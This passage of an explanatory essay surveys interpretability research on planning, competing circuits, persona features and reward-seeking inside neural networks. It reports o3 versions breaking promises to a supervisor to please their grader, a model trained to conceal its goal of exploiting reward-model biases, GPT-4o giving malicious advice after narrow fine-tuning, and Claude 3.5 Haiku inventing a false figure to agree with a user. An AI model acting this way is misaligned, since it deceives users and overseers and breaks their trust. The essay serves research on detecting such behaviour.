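Researchers can now read some of the activity inside a trained network, then check their reading by changing the activity and watching what the network does. They have found learned planning, competing circuits and false signals. None of the studies described here shows a part that misrepresents its work to the rest of the network for its own gain.

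### Planning, and whose goal it serves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activity as input, to predict whether, and in which direction, the network would later push a box off each square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network must have been representing its future moves.

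Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. The network seemed to build these routes from both ends, and sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate.

To check that the network acts on its plans, they designed levels with a short solution and a long one. They then altered the activity in one layer at a time, so that it marked the short route as unused and the long one as planned. This is how often the network went on to solve the level the long way:

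| Alteration | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the player's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random change of similar size | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Plan for a box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random change of similar size | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A network that searches like this comes close to being a mesa-optimizer. But its goal appears to be the one that training rewarded, since the routes take boxes to targets. Nothing in the study suggests that the planning circuitry is biased towards some routes for reasons unrelated to solving the level. The probes might have missed such a bias, however, because they tested only for moves and pushes. If the circuitry also favoured routes along the left-hand wall, for example, someone would have to check whether this made the network fail any levels.

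In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced each other. Then they tested their findings on the original model.

In one test, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made it end the line with "habit" instead. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

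This plan helps produce the rhyme the user asked for. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They could easily have missed a part with another goal.

### Competition without cheating

Claude 3.5 Haiku also contains circuits that suppress other circuits. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress this group and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the group stays active and the model declines to guess.

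The "known answer" features sometimes activate when the model doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name activated some of these features, and the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer when they suppressed those features strongly enough.

The rest of the model relied on a signal that normally means an answer is available, but here the signal was false. There is no evidence, though, that the circuit gained anything. The model can usually, but not always, answer questions about familiar names, so a circuit that responds to familiarity will sometimes be wrong, much as the travel program's memory module was wrong about "latest". The explanation is also incomplete. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

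Circuits with unrelated jobs may interact very little. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives the example of one circuit that recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another that does arithmetic with months. If they interfered with each other, the network might get both wrong, so training should keep them separate. This argument is theoretical, and it doesn't apply to circuits that do the same job in different ways.

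Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a case of that kind in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained small two-layer networks to label handwritten characters. Each problem showed two characters with their labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them. A network could copy the label from the matching example, or it could choose between the two labels shown by using the pairing of character and label it had learned in training. To tell which strategy a network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels. A network that copies gives the new label, while one that uses the learned pairing gives the old one.

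The network first relied on copying, but remembering slowly replaced it. The two strategies competed for the first layer, which has to work differently for each, but they shared the second. Remembering also helped copying develop. When only copying could solve the training problems, networks had trouble learning unless they were given the second layer of a network that had ended up remembering.

Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model, whose loss one can write as

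(*L*₁ + *μ*) × *L*₂ + *α*‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖²

*L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how far copying and remembering are from complete. The vectors *a* and *d* are the components that only copying and only remembering use. The number *μ* makes remembering slightly better in the end, and *α* penalises having both. They set *μ* and *α* to 0.1. If the shared components are complete, and *a* and *d* each have length 1 when complete, the losses are:

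| What the network has learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 |
| Copying only | 0.1 |
| Both in full | 0.1 |
| Remembering only | 0 |

Copying is quicker to learn because *a* contains fewer numbers, so the loss soon falls to about 0.1. But adding half of the remembering component lowers the loss to 0.05, and training can keep lowering it by building up *d* and removing *a*.

Copying therefore faded despite its early lead. Singh and colleagues then made copying easier by changing the problems so that the matching example was identical to the character in question. With this change, copying persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer ones. The outcome seems to have depended on which strategy reduced the shared loss more. This competition would count as opportunism only if a strategy won by sending false signals while making the loss worse.

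### Characters and voices

Some parts of a language model represent a whole character, which makes them sound more like rival agents. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave the model GPT-4o extra training on bad answers in one narrow subject, and it began to give malicious answers on other subjects too. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, it suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

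Wang and colleagues split the model's activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after retraining. A "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models.

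They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its early training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so making the villain more active lowers the loss on the bad examples. The villain's other habits come with it, like the hitchhiking traits in theories of how training spreads behaviour.

Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's activity before anyone had trained a misaligned version, and compared it with random controls. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the features'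 origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A feature can represent a villain who has plans without having any interest in its own survival. In one of OpenAI's experiments, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made the model misbehave, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely stopped the misbehaviour. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. One would expect a part that could protect its own influence to resist retraining more than this. But the retraining was brief, and Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

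Language models can also produce several characters in one piece of reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' output more often contained questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and internal disagreement. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, strengthening a feature for conversational surprise (the "Oh!" of someone noticing something) raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%.

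The dialogue can develop without being directly rewarded. Kim and colleagues trained another small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it questioned and contradicted itself more as training went on. By step 120, its reasoning contained two distinguishable voices that referred to themselves as "we".

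It is much less clear whether these voices are parts of the model. A second AI model identified them by reading the text. When Kim and colleagues tested that second model on transcripts of human debates, it attributed 82% of the words correctly with two speakers, but only 69% with four. One network wrote all the voices and was rewarded for the final answer, so a voice that won an argument with a false claim would usually have lowered the whole network's reward. The disagreement looks more like the chess network's search for the opponent's strongest reply.

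*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models internal groups like this mathematically, treating parts of a network as subagents with their own utilities. It works out when combining the subagents can benefit them all and when some must lose. The theory could help researchers describe a conflict once they have found one. But it doesn't show that a real network contains such subagents, and a subagent can lose out without being cheated.

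### Goals picked up from training

The strongest evidence that training can change what a model aims at comes from experiments on whole models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. They wanted to know whether the model tries to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Such an aim is hard to detect in ordinary use because a grader usually rewards what the developers want.

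They therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other's, these are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
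|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compare rates on other tasks by their log-odds, because a large change can look small when rates are near 0% or 100%. On that scale, the gap in promise-breaking grows from 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader valued honesty.

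They also tested the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users sometimes seemed to favour the grader slightly. In o3, the trend towards the grader was clear on some coding tasks and weaker on others. Even so, the experiment gives good evidence that this training run made the model more responsive to its grader.

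Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how the whole model behaves, so their results don't show that one part of o3 was a rival to the others. They also describe Anthropic's finding that steering a later model, Claude Fable 5, against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, whereas suppressing a rival part should have raised it.

The same distinction applies to a hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Other researchers had trained a model to cater to supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation. One supposed bias favored poems with an extra verse about the poem itself.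 Suppressing the features for the biases reduced the model's chance of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model hid its goal from users, but the features influenced its writing directly, and there is no sign that they misled other parts of the model.

### How to test for an opportunistic part

Some false reports have no motive behind them. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two simultaneous routes, one that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

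Another example looks more suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to find a cosine it couldn't work out and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5, presented 0.8 as the cosine, and used that false number in the next step of its written calculation. The model may have learned to agree with users, but nothing suggests that the circuit doing the division gained at the expense of other circuits.

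To detect opportunism, researchers would have to measure gain as well as falsehood. Take the "known answer" signal, with invented numbers. Suppose a model recognises the names in 100 questions but has only 40 of the answers. An accurate signal would make it answer those 40. An exaggerated signal makes it answer 30 more, of which it guesses 3 correctly. Its total score depends on how training treats mistakes:

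| Scoring in training | Accurate signal | Exaggerated signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one | 40 | 16 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 40 | 43 |

The exaggeration lowers the network's reward under the first scoring rule but raises it under the second, even if it annoys users. Researchers could tell which case they have by replacing the signal with an accurate one and checking whether the training score rises.

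A harmful signal could still be an ordinary error. To test whether the circuit gains influence because its signals are false, researchers could continue training two copies of the network, correcting the signal in only one, and regularly measure how much disabling the circuit changes each copy's behaviour. Opportunism would become a serious possibility if the circuit gained more influence in the uncorrected copy while that copy scored worse. Researchers would need to repeat the test with smaller training steps and less momentum to rule out a lag like the one Lan and colleagues found. They could also block the exaggeration and see whether it returned in another form.

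It would be sensible to try this test first on a network with a known cheat, as Højmark and colleagues tried their method on models with known aims. One candidate is the version of the travel program whose memory module learns to label every record "certain". If the test missed that module, its failure to find a cheat in an ordinary network would be very weak evidence that there was none. This is a concern with present tools, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that theirs could well miss the computation that matters most for safety.
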